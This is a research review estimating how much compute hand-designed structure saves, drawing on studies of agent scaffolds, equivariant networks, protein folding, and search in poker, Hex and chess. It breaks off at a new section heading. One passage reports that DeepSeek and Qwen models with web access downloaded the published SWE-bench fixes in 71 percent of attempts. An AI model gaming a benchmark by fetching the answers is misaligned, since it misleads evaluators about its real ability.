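Davidson and colleagues describe their work as non-experimental because they relied on results in other papers instead of running their own tests. Developers may have picked benchmarks that suited their methods. Some of the larger models had also received too little training for their size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with a different family of models, it fell from over 9 to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller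 one, so the calculation was meaningless. They also suspect that combining improvements gives less than the product of their separate gains.

The measure cannot be applied to many agents. A language model with no scaffold cannot browse the web or run a program, so no amount of training would let it match an agent that can. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many of the scaffolds they discussed. Eli and Joel, who extended the survey for the risk assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate how the gains grow over time and concluded that the existing data were not good enough.

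### A hundredfold saving or hardly any difference

By 2026 there was enough data to compare agents. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both accuracy and cost. It covers 18 models and typically runs each in both a scaffold made for the benchmark and a general-purpose one. In the strongest cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The paper compares this saving to two years of progress in models, because the price of a given level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year.

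They also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after allowing for price and benchmark. But a scaffold's effect depended on the model. On GAIA, a set of questions that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, a specialised scaffold raised some models' scores and lowered others'. A model that beat another in one of the two scaffolds had only a 58 percent chance of beating it in the other.

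Liu and Han (2026) got a very different result in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in three production scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. Most runs used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests for the solutions. They also reran every model with nothing changed to see how much scores vary by chance. In early trials with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71 percent of their attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

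No scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hardest problems, each scaffold scored highest with two models, and two scaffolds tied on the seventh model. On a larger set of 447 problems, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by less than 2 points when averaged over four models. Changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome on 13 percent of the hardest problems, as did rerunning the same scaffold, while changing the model altered the outcome on 26 percent.

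There were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, probably because it didn't ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest problems, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10 percent more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another.

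These results are fairly easy to reconcile. Gundlach and colleagues measured specialised scaffolds against one general scaffold, and they warn that a different baseline would have given different results. The specialised scaffolds may also fit their benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere. Liu and Han compared mature products that all have to handle many kinds of programming work, and they used newer models, which may need less guidance.

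Variation between runs also explains some of the gap. When Liu and Han ran a DeepSeek model on the larger set, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another. On the second run, two of them were 3.4 points apart, which would have looked like a real effect if that had been the only run. Similar variation may explain part of a result in *ReCreate* (2026), which reports that five scaffolds using GPT-4o solved 184 of 300 software problems between them, while the best one solved 147. The paper treats the other 37 as problems that a better scaffold could solve. But if a rerun changes 13 percent of outcomes, about half of them for the better, running the best scaffold a second time would solve about 20 problems that it missed the first time.

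The two headline figures also measure different things, and a small difference in accuracy can go with a large difference in cost. Suppose spending ten times as much adds 5 points to a score. A scaffold that is 5 points better at the same cost can match the original scaffold's score for a tenth of the money, and one that is 10 points better can match it for a hundredth. Gundlach and colleagues' curves also pool all the models used in each scaffold, so some of the hundredfold saving may come from a cheaper model reaching the same score.

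Neither comparison gives the hybrid factor, because every model in them had some kind of scaffold. Both also concern the resources needed to run a finished model, so neither directly estimates how much training a scaffold could replace.

Liu and Han's results give some evidence about which hand-written parts matter. With every call, Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 and gives the model only a command line. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest problems when run in Claude Code and 37 when run in mini-SWE-agent. Removing Claude Code's editing tools, removing its command line, or using a version from a year earlier changed the older Claude Opus 5's result by at most one problem. This counts against Marcus's view that Claude Code owes its success to its elaborate symbolic code.

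A general model still needs a basic connection to the outside world. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19 percent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73 percent with a full one. In programming, most of the benefit of hand-written software may therefore come from a loop, a command line and reliable handling of inputs and outputs, which are quick to write and need no expert knowledge of the problem.

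### With a scaffold and without one

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that the agent studies lack. They gave GPT-5.4-mini 3,900 questions about what people in a story believe, want or know about one another. Asked directly, it averaged 49 percent, and the larger GPT-5.4 averaged 62 percent. They then had other AI models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, using a small sample of the questions with answers. With these, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 76 percent across all the scaffolds and 91 percent with the best one. A scaffold that people had designed for this kind of question reached 94 percent.

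A good scaffold was worth more than moving to the larger model, so the compute-equivalent gain must be greater than the ratio of the two models' training compute, which OpenAI has not published. The gain is also narrow, because the best scaffolds sorted questions by benchmark, forced answers into the right format and used ordinary code for reasoning the model did unreliably. One of the four benchmarks was so regular that some scaffolds could answer nearly all its questions with fixed rules.

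GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash scored 27 points apart without the human-designed scaffold, but with it they scored 93.9 and 94.1 percent. When the hand-written part does most of the reasoning, the model's ability hardly matters. If people could write such a scaffold for every kind of work, they would save a great deal of training compute, but this one relies on knowing what the questions will look like.

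### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

A more capable model might work out useful procedures for itself, leaving little for the scaffold to add. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) discusses this hypothesis and reports that better models and more reasoning often helped more than changes to the agent around them, but agents specialised for a task still had an advantage in its tests. Developers can also train a model to imitate its scaffold, as *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) attempts with models of the same size.

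Scaffolds can add fewer percentage points to a stronger model's score. With scaffolds from the same five AI builders, Qian and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 26 points and that of the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash by 11. Gemini did slightly worse with the scaffolds on two benchmarks where it was already good.

But better models have fewer points left to gain. The scaffolds of Qian and colleagues removed nearly the same share of each model's mistakes, 51 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 46 percent for Gemini.

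*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested whether stronger models depend less on their scaffold by running five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. Starace predicted before collecting data that they would, but the prediction failed. On the harder questions, the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model tested, varied by 28 points between scaffolds, more than the scores of the smaller Claude models did. GPT-5.5's score varied by only about 6 points.

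The 28-point gap excludes attempts that a software fault may have spoiled, and it falls to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two. Starace left the models' extended reasoning switched off, so a scaffold with a separate planning step may have done planning that the models could otherwise have done themselves. His result is good evidence against a simple rule that scaffolds matter less as models improve, but it is a poor guide to the size of a scaffold's effect in ordinary use.

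Scaffolds may help more as models improve, and then less. A model has to be good enough to use a scaffold before it can benefit from one. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefited more from step-by-step reasoning, and that small models struggled to learn to use tools. A later model may then be good enough to do without the scaffold. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol needed Zeng and Wang's procedure to do well, but the newer GPT-6 Astra did not.

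Developers keep writing new scaffolds for tasks that are still too long or complicated for the latest models, so the overall benefit could persist even if each scaffold soon becomes unnecessary. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, although they say their data can't show a trend over time. Liu and Han cite some evidence against this expectation. With a fixed model, 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant improvement and nearly doubled its token use.

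A scaffold that helps today's models reduces the compute needed for transformative AI only if it, or a successor, still helps models at that level of ability. Many measurements of progress also already include scaffolds. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of the length of tasks AI can complete. A forecaster who extends METR's trend and then applies a separate discount for scaffolds would count some of the same benefit twice.

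## Does built-in structure help more or less as compute grows?

Most of the savings described so far come from systems far smaller than a transformative one would be. EMPA learned simple video games, and the Tufts robot moved three or four blocks. To use these savings in a forecast, we need to know how they change when compute grows by ten or more orders of magnitude, and the four views depend on different answers. On Sutton's account, the saving fades until the built-in part becomes a handicap. The case for building in objects and causes requires the saving to last. Byrnes's view requires it to be enormous at human-level ability, whatever it is at lower levels. Relying on scaffolds can still work if the saving fades, as long as a new scaffold replaces the old one in time.

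### The compute needed for equal error

A scaling law makes the disagreement precise. Write a model's error as L = F × C^−γ, where C is training compute, γ is the scaling exponent and F is the error at one unit of compute. Let s stand for a model with built-in structure and u for one without. The two have the same error when

F_u × C_u^−γ_u = F_s × C_s^−γ_s.

Rearranging gives C_u^γ_u = (F_u/F_s) × C_s^γ_s, and raising both sides to the power 1/γ_u gives the compute the unstructured model needs:

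C_u = (F_u/F_s)^(1/γ_u) × C_s^(γ_s/γ_u).

The hybrid factor is C_s/C_u, the compute the structured model needs to reach a given error divided by the compute the unstructured model needs. If the two models' error falls with compute at the same exponent, the factor is the same at every scale. For example, if the built-in structure halves the error at any given compute and both exponents are 0.25, the unstructured model needs 2^4 = 16 times the compute to match the structured one, whether the structured one uses 10^4 units or 10^24.

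If the structured model has a larger exponent, its saving grows with compute. Suppose, for illustration, that F is the same for both models, γ_u is 0.20 and γ_s is 0.25. Then C_u = C_s^1.25. A structured model that uses 10^4 units of compute matches an unstructured one that uses 10^5, a tenfold saving. At 10^8 units, the unstructured model needs 10^10 to match it, a hundredfold saving.

If we swap the two exponents and let F_u be twice F_s, the structured model needs 2.5 times less compute than the other model at 10^4 units, breaks even at about 10^6, and needs 2.5 times as much at 10^8, which is consistent with the bitter lesson.

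The best measurements come from physics, where designers can build in a symmetry that they know to be true.

### Colliding objects

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of transformer trained on simulated scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide. Given the objects at two moments, each model predicts where they will be at the next. One kind is a standard transformer. The other is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections, so rotating the whole scene is guaranteed to rotate its prediction in the same way.

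With training budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP and practically unlimited data, the fitted error was 1.03 × C^−0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.14 × C^−0.236 for the equivariant one, where C is training compute. The equivariant network had about half the error at every budget. The fitted curves imply that the standard transformer needs about 20 times as much compute to reach the same error at the bottom of the range and 9 times as much at the top.

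The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two exponents overlap almost completely (0.213 to 0.284 for the standard transformer and 0.212 to 0.267 for the equivariant one), so the results are as compatible with a constant or slowly growing saving as with a shrinking one. If the point estimates were exactly right, the saving would shrink as compute grows and disappear at around 10^27 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs today. Brehmer and colleagues describe the advantage as roughly constant over the range they tested and make no claim about what happens beyond it.

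They also measured the saving in data separately from the saving in compute. They held compute at 10^18 FLOP and varied the number of distinct training examples over five orders of magnitude. With few examples, the equivariant network did much better than the standard transformer. When the transformer was trained on randomly rotated and shifted versions of its examples, a technique called data augmentation, it caught up after enough passes through the data. With plenty of distinct examples, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network still had the lower error. So augmentation can make up for missing data, but it did not remove the equivariant network's advantage in compute.

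That advantage is measured in FLOP, which can be misleading because two models with the same FLOP count could differ up to tenfold in training time. The equivariant network does many small operations that leave a graphics chip partly idle. In the worst case, the slowdown would cancel most of the 9- to 20-fold saving, though better software could recover some of the loss.

The standard transformer also had some structure built in by hand. Both networks predicted a single movement for each object, which kept the objects rigid and substantially improved accuracy in early tests. The experiment therefore measures what rotational symmetry adds to a design that already keeps objects rigid.

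### Forces between atoms

In a different experiment, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the saving grows very fast as compute increases. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* compares four kinds of network, each with a different amount of geometry built in. They were trained on 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms from the atoms' types and positions. Chemists can calculate the energy and forces from quantum mechanics, but slowly.

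| Network | Built-in geometry | Exponent γ | F (C in units of 10^15 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 0.928 |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 0.775 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 0.488 |
| eSEN | Finer directional features that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 0.703 |

The confidence intervals for these exponents are narrow and don't overlap. The advantage also grew with scale when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical chips, so idle hardware doesn't explain it.

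For eSEN and the unconstrained network, the formula becomes C_u ≈ 7 × C_s^2.84, in units of 10^15 FLOP. The largest unconstrained network had 79 million parameters and trained on about 920 million atoms, using about 4 × 10^17 FLOP. According to the fitted curves, eSEN reaches the same error with 4 × 10^15 FLOP, about a hundredth as much. Matching an eSEN trained with 10^17 FLOP would take the unconstrained network about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 30,000 times as much. The hundredfold difference is close to what was observed, but the larger one relies on extending the unconstrained network's curve nearly four orders of magnitude beyond its largest run.

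Rewarding symmetry during training didn't have the same effect. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a penalty for predictions that failed to turn with the molecule, checking each example in five random orientations. This took six times as much compute per example but didn't change the compute exponent. Data augmentation prevented overfitting when they reused a small data set many times, but the exponent was still about 0.14.

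The size of the effect is hard to explain by symmetry alone. A molecule with n atoms has 3n coordinates, and ignoring its position and orientation removes only six of them. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) derives a relative gain in the exponent of 6/(3n − 6) from removing those six. For 20 atoms the gain is 11 percent, which would raise the unconstrained exponent from 0.142 to 0.158. The measured exponent for eSEN is 2.8 times the unconstrained one, which would fit the theory only for molecules of about three atoms.

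Ngo and Ravanbakhsh suggest that symmetry does more than reduce the number of dimensions, but their networks may also differ in other useful ways. GemNet-OC has a better exponent than EGNN, even though EGNN's internal features turn with the molecule and GemNet-OC's don't. GemNet-OC also processes four atoms at a time, while EGNN processes two. eSEN's exponent improved when its directional features became more detailed, although every version of eSEN preserves rotational symmetry equally well. A good part of the apparent benefit of symmetry may therefore come from a richer description of the geometry. That would still be a benefit of hand design, but it would be harder to carry over to another subject.

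The networks were also small, because each had to fit in the memory of one graphics chip. The largest eSEN had 3.7 million parameters.

### Larger networks with less built in

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a plain transformer, without rotational symmetry or any notion of neighbouring atoms. It stopped improving almost immediately, so they left it out of the comparison. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, got a plain transformer to work on the same collection of molecules. They trained it first on rounded energies and forces, then on the exact values. It learned by itself to pay most attention to nearby atoms, and its attention dropped off at about the distances where designers usually set a cutoff by hand.

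A billion-parameter version was competitive with eSEN on energies and forces, given the same training compute and data. If Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves applied to every unstructured network, this one would have been far behind. At least some of the gap they measured probably came from the particular unstructured network they used and how they trained it. This is a general problem with such comparisons, since an unstructured design can do badly only because nobody has yet found the right way to train it.

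Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, tested whether built-in geometry becomes less useful with scale. Their network must learn rotational symmetry, but two optional encodings give it the angles and distances between atoms. They trained it with and without these encodings, at two sizes and on two amounts of data. The table shows how much the error changed when they removed both encodings.

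| Parameters | Training examples | Change in force error | Change in energy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | +9% | +20% |
| 35 million | 102 million | +9% | +15% |
| 85 million | 4 million | +10% | +8% |
| 85 million | 102 million | +3% | −4% |

With the larger network and the larger data set, the encodings hardly helped with forces and slightly hurt with energies. More data alone did little for the smaller network, which suggests that a network needs both enough capacity and enough examples to learn the geometry. Removing the encodings also made the larger network run 3.6 times as fast.

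Four comparisons are too few for a scaling law, but they suggest that the benefit fades with scale. They don't test strict symmetry, because both versions left out rotational symmetry. Qu and colleagues also kept several other assumptions. For example, their design computes forces from the slope of the energy, which guarantees that energy is conserved, because they expected conservation to be hard to learn precisely. The most valuable component was a very general one that lets every atom exchange information with every other. Removing it from the larger network, which already lacked the encodings and was trained on the larger data set, raised the energy error by half.

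*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) treats the matter as unresolved. It cites evidence that the efficiency gains from equivariance often disappear once comparisons account for the extra parameters it adds, and notes that few people have measured reliable scaling laws for these models. Aditi Krishnapriyan contributed to this review and to the papers by Kreiman's and Qu's teams, so the three are not independent. Even so, Kreiman's largest network was more than ten times the size of any that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained, and Qu's larger data set had three times as many examples as theirs. The results make it unsafe to assume that the saving from equivariance will keep growing rapidly.

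### Protein folding

Protein folding is the best-known case of developers removing structure from a successful system. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular 3D shape. In 2021 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which had a lot of geometry built in, predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. Its final stage, the structure module, positioned the parts of the protein using calculations that worked the same way however the protein was rotated or shifted. Before that, the network kept a record for every pair of amino acids and updated each record by considering triangles of three amino acids. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network could use the records for the first two pairs to update the third.

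AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, replaced the structure module with a general transformer but kept the triangle operations. *SeedFold* (2025), ByteDance's paper on a similar system, points out that such a transformer needs much more data to generalise well. Experiments had supplied only about 180,000 structures, so the ByteDance team assembled 26.5 million training examples, nearly all predicted by AlphaFold 2, but still drew half of each training mix from the experimental structures.

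AlphaFold 2's built-in geometry thus reached the new, less structured system through its training data. A fair hybrid factor would have to account for this dependence and include the compute that AlphaFold 2 used to make those predictions.

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the pair records and triangles. It consists of ordinary transformer blocks and learns about rotation from randomly rotated examples. The largest version has 3 billion parameters and trained on about 9 million structures, again mostly predictions from earlier systems. The following scores measure how well the predicted overall shape matches the actual one, where 1 is perfect.

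| System | Pair records | Looks up related proteins | Easier test (CAMEO22) | Harder test (CASP14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | Yes | No | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | No | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

ESMFold is a fairer comparison for SimpleFold than AlphaFold 2, which has the extra information from related proteins. SimpleFold does slightly better than ESMFold on the harder test and slightly worse on the easier one, and larger versions of it do better. This shows that a system can predict protein shapes well without triangles, but not that doing so takes less compute, because the systems differ in size and training data and SimpleFold also relies on a separate protein language model with 3 billion parameters.

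Most leading systems still use triangles, even though they take a lot of compute. The model has to process each pair of positions in the chain with every possible third position, so, as *TurboPairFormer* (2026) notes, doubling the length of the training examples makes the attention step take eight times as much compute. The ByteDance team kept the pair records and found that widening them improved accuracy more than adding layers did, so in that case extra compute helped most when it went into the hand-designed part.

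*Triangles Are All You Need* (Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues, November 2026) tested a lower-compute substitute in a reduced version of RosettaFold-3, another leading system. RosettaFold-3 normally has two kinds of triangle operation, and replacing one of them did not reduce accuracy. Replacing both lowered the accuracy score for single proteins only from 0.641 to 0.629, but lowered the score for places where two proteins meet from 0.290 to 0.251. The test proteins were often longer than the fragments used in training, which may account for some of the loss. The substitute still combines information from three positions, so the experiment compares one built-in structure with another.

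Developers have therefore mostly dropped strict rotational symmetry but kept the triangles, which are a way of reasoning about the relations between parts. A plausible reason is that rotation is easy to teach with data, since a program can rotate a known structure any number of times and each result is a correct new example. Rotated examples don't teach a model how to reason about the relations between parts. If this is right, the built-in structure most likely to lose its value is the kind that developers can easily turn into training data.

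### From exact symmetries to language and planning

Rotational symmetry is unusually safe to build in. A molecule's energy is exactly the same whichever way the molecule faces, so the assumption stays correct however accurate the network becomes. Even in physics, designers have to state the symmetry carefully. Turning a scene on its side changes how objects fall unless gravity turns with it, so Brehmer and colleagues gave their network the direction of gravity and rotated it with everything else. Creed and colleagues describe newer methods that relax the symmetry for systems in which some directions differ from others.

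Rules about language and everyday planning are rarely exact. Replacing a word with a synonym usually preserves the meaning of a sentence, but it can change what a contract requires. Moving a delivery from Tuesday to Wednesday usually doesn't affect the rest of the plan, unless Wednesday is a public holiday. Renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does, but it may confuse the next person who reads the code.

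An assumption that is only mostly true puts a floor under the model's error. With the illustrative exponents from before and F equal to 1 for both models, suppose the structured model's assumption fails often enough to add 0.02 to its error. At 10^4 units of compute, its error is 0.12, and the unstructured model needs four times as much compute to match it. At 10^8 units, the structured model's error is 0.030 and the unstructured model's is 0.025. No amount of compute will get the structured model's error below 0.02, despite its better exponent. A designer can lower the floor by writing in the exceptions, which takes more human work, or by letting the model override the rule, which leaves it more to learn.

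The physics experiments also used very little compute by the standards of language models. Brehmer and colleagues' largest budget, 10^19 FLOP, is about a fifty-millionth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Small errors in the exponents matter a great deal when extrapolating that far. Suppose a forecaster measures a tenfold saving at 10^19 FLOP and knows that the ratio of the two exponents is 1, give or take 10 percent. At 10^29 FLOP, the saving could be anything from a hundredfold to nothing, even if the built-in assumption is exactly true.

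## Can a larger network replace hand-written search?

Built-in symmetry reduces what a network has to learn. A hand-written search procedure, like the one AlphaZero uses to look ahead, instead adds computation after training, so the same network can do better by running more times.

We can measure how much compute hand-written search saves by removing it and finding how much larger the network must be to perform as well. Researchers have made this comparison most often in games, where playing strength is easy to score.

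### Poker

The best-known figure comes from Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University and later joined OpenAI. On the podcast No Priors, he recalled that adding search improved his program as much as making the model and its training 100,000 times larger would have. In the first three years of his PhD, he had scaled the program up by a factor of about 100.

The program sorted similar hands into groups and played every hand in a group the same way. It had no neural network, but Brown treats the number of groups as roughly equivalent to the number of parameters. In 2015 his team challenged four top poker professionals with a version that had trained for about two months on a thousand processors, and it lost. Brown noticed that the professionals stopped to think about difficult hands, while his program always acted instantly.

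The Stanford lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026) trace the comparison to an experiment in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). Brown and Sandholm worked out a rough strategy for a whole poker game in advance, then used search to calculate a finer strategy for the rest of the hand when new shared cards appeared. They tested this on three simplified games and measured how much each strategy would lose per hand to a perfect opponent, in thousandths of the standard minimum bet.

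| Game | 200 groups, no search | Most groups tested, no search | 200 groups, best search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small game, search after three shared cards | 88.7 | 9.1 (30,000 groups) | 9.6 |
| Large game, search after three shared cards | 283.7 | 41.4 (30,000 groups) | 49.1 |
| Game with search after the fourth shared card | 684.6 | 345.5 (20,000 groups) | 113.3 |

The third game fits Brown's figure. Using 100 times as many groups roughly halved the loss, while search cut it to a sixth. If every further hundredfold increase halved the loss again, the program would need about 36 million groups to match search, or 180,000 times as many as it started with. But each sequence of bets had only 55 million different situations to sort, and a program with a separate group for each would lose nothing from grouping. The loss must fall faster than this as the number of groups approaches 55 million,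 so 180,000 is probably too high.

In the other two games, no such extrapolation is necessary: 30,000 groups without search did slightly better than 200 groups with it, so search was worth a little less than a 150-fold increase in the number of groups. Brown's figure of 100,000 is a fair reading of one game, but the same paper supports a figure of 100 to 150 for the other two.

Search transformed the program's results. Brown spent the next year or so scaling it up, and in January 2017 the new version beat four top professionals by a wide margin. Later versions looked only a few moves ahead, so they needed much less compute to run. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, by Brown, Sandholm and Amos, describes a program that beat two earlier top programs using a four-core processor. A program that strong would previously have needed a supercomputer. A six-player version cost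 less than $150 to train. Brown thinks people could have built it 20 years earlier if they had known the method, which makes poker one of the clearest cases of a hand-written procedure replacing training compute.

### Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) directly measured how compute used to train a network trades off against compute used to run it. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. On the largest board, he then varied the number of positions the search examined before each move, from 1 to 512.

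Each tenfold increase in training compute made it possible to cut running compute about fifteenfold without weakening play. This continued until the program examined only one position and so was no longer searching. At that rate, cutting running compute by a factor of 512 takes about 200 times as much training compute.

Jones had expected that improving play would take much less running compute than training compute, so he was surprised that training could replace running compute so easily. He suggests the difference is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up.

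The exchange rate also determines which split between training and play uses the least total compute. One percent more training compute saves about 1.18 percent of the compute used in play, so extra training lowers the total until training has used about 1.18 times as much compute as all later play. The more games a program will play, the more it should therefore train and the less it should search in each game.

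These were very small systems. The largest training runs used about 10^17 FLOP, and *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) puts the compute for searching with one of Jones's networks at about 4.1 million FLOP per position. All the networks also learned from games played with a 64-position search. Jones showed that more training can replace search during play, but he didn't try to train a network without search.

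### Chess

Stockfish 17, the strongest chess program in 2025 according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), combines classical search with a neural network. Its network is small and specialised so that it can evaluate positions quickly. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested how well a much larger network could play without looking ahead. They trained transformers to predict Stockfish 16's estimate of the chance of winning after each possible move. The resulting program plays the move with the highest prediction.

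They also ran a tournament against other programs and measured playing strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64 percent of the game points between them.

| Player | Parameters | Search during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind transformer | 9 million | No | 2025 |
| DeepMind transformer | 136 million | No | 2259 |
| DeepMind transformer | 270 million | No | 2299 |
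| AlphaZero's position-judging network | 27.6 million | No | 1992 |
| AlphaZero | 27.6 million | 400 simulations per move | 2470 |
| Stockfish 16 | – | 50 milliseconds for each possible move | 2711 |

Search added 478 points to AlphaZero's network. The largest transformer, with about ten times as many parameters, was 307 points stronger than that network without search. Doubling the transformer's size added about 60 points at first and 40 later. If gains of that size continued, a transformer would match AlphaZero at 2 to 5 billion parameters, or 70 to 190 times the size of AlphaZero's network. This estimate is rough because the two systems learned in different ways, and Ruoss and colleagues warn against comparing them too directly. They also found it unclear whether a larger network could ever catch up with Stockfish.

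The large transformer probably used about as much compute per move as AlphaZero did with search. It runs once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and processes 79 symbols each time. At two FLOP per parameter per symbol, that comes to 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP. AlphaZero's network applies most of its weights to each of the 64 squares, so 400 evaluations take about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP.

Hand-written search also produced the transformer's training data. Stockfish supplied 15 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of the program 8,864 days. The DeepMind team also used Stockfish during play, because the transformer sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When the transformer's top five moves all had an estimated chance of winning above 99 percent, Stockfish checked them and chose one.

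*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, a more recent network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, plays at grandmaster level using a single pass to choose each move. BT4 learned from games played with tree search, so its training also depended on a written procedure. Its developers also built in knowledge of chess. Ruoss and colleagues report that networks from the Leela team's *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) beat their own transformers of similar size with fewer FLOP, because of chess-specific design changes.

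### Search that a model learns to do itself

Language models can also try out options by writing down their reasoning before they answer. In Latent Space's 2025 interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that developers had once built elaborate scaffolds, software that called a model many times to get it to reason. Reasoning models made much of this software unnecessary and sometimes did better without it. He expected today's scaffolds to be "washed away by scale" too.

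If that happens, people will no longer have to write the procedure, but running it will still take compute. A model that reasons for an hour uses an hour of running compute whether it learned to do so or a programmer wrote the procedure. The model also has to be good enough to benefit from extra reasoning. Brown thinks that extra reasoning would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

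By 2026, models had learned to do shorter searches themselves, but hand-written scaffolds still managed the longest ones. In his Stanford slides, Brown wrote that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and its olympiad model for hours. Scaffolds ran for days or weeks.

### Training a model on its own scaffold

Jingchu Gai, Adam Block and Andrej Risteski ran the most direct test of whether a model can absorb its scaffold, in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They ran a model inside a scaffold, recorded everything the combined system did, and trained a student model on the records. They then tested the student on new problems without the scaffold.

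The first models had only 680,000 parameters. One task was to write correctly nested brackets, and another was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box through a small maze. One scaffold let the model propose a step, estimated the chance of still finishing correctly, and tended to undo steps that lowered that chance. The other was A* search, which keeps a list of positions and repeatedly explores the one that looks closest to a solution. At each position, it considered only the two moves the model rated highest.

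Student models the same size as the original model did worse than the scaffold. Those trained from scratch did worse even than the original model working alone, while those that started from the original model performed about as well as it did. Longer training, 20 times as many records and a wider mix of puzzles hardly helped.

Larger students did better. On Sokoban, the largest students, about eight times the size of the original model, overtook the step-undoing scaffold. No student caught up with the A* search scaffold, which solved nearly every puzzle, but the gap narrowed from 65 percentage points to 13 as students grew.

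Writing out more reasoning could also make up for the missing scaffold. In a third task, models worked through arithmetic expressions with 20 operations. The scaffold sampled 16 candidates for each step and used a perfect checker to pick a correct one. Models that had learned to write only a few steps did far worse alone than with the scaffold, but those that wrote 19 or all 20 steps matched it. Accuracy jumped between 18 and 19 steps, perhaps because a model that stopped at 18 still had to do two operations without writing them down.

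Gai and colleagues then tested the language model Qwen3, in a version with 1.7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. Alone, it solved about 31 percent of the problems. The scaffold arranged calls to the model in a tree. In the largest version, 64 calls tried the problem independently, 16 more each combined four of those attempts into a new solution, four more combined those solutions in the same way, and one wrote the final answer. With these 85 calls, the model solved 43.6 percent.

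Students of the same size levelled off at about 36 percent, and did much worse when trained on records from the largest trees. Training more of their weights added only about two points. But a student with 4 billion parameters did better than the scaffold it learned from.

That result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Gai and colleagues seem to have compared model sizes using a tree of only four calls. If so, nobody has shown that the larger student can match a tree of 85 calls. The larger model was probably also better at mathematics already, so it could have outperformed the scaffold without learning to search. Even so, the same-size results show that a model can carry out every step of a search and still be unable to learn the whole procedure from ordinary training on records of the search.

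Some searches are too long to teach this way. Gai and colleagues used the same kind of tree with QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write olympiad proofs. Trees of five to seven calls brought no clear improvement. A tree of 40 calls did, but its records were about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times what the model can read at once.

### Finding a path in one pass

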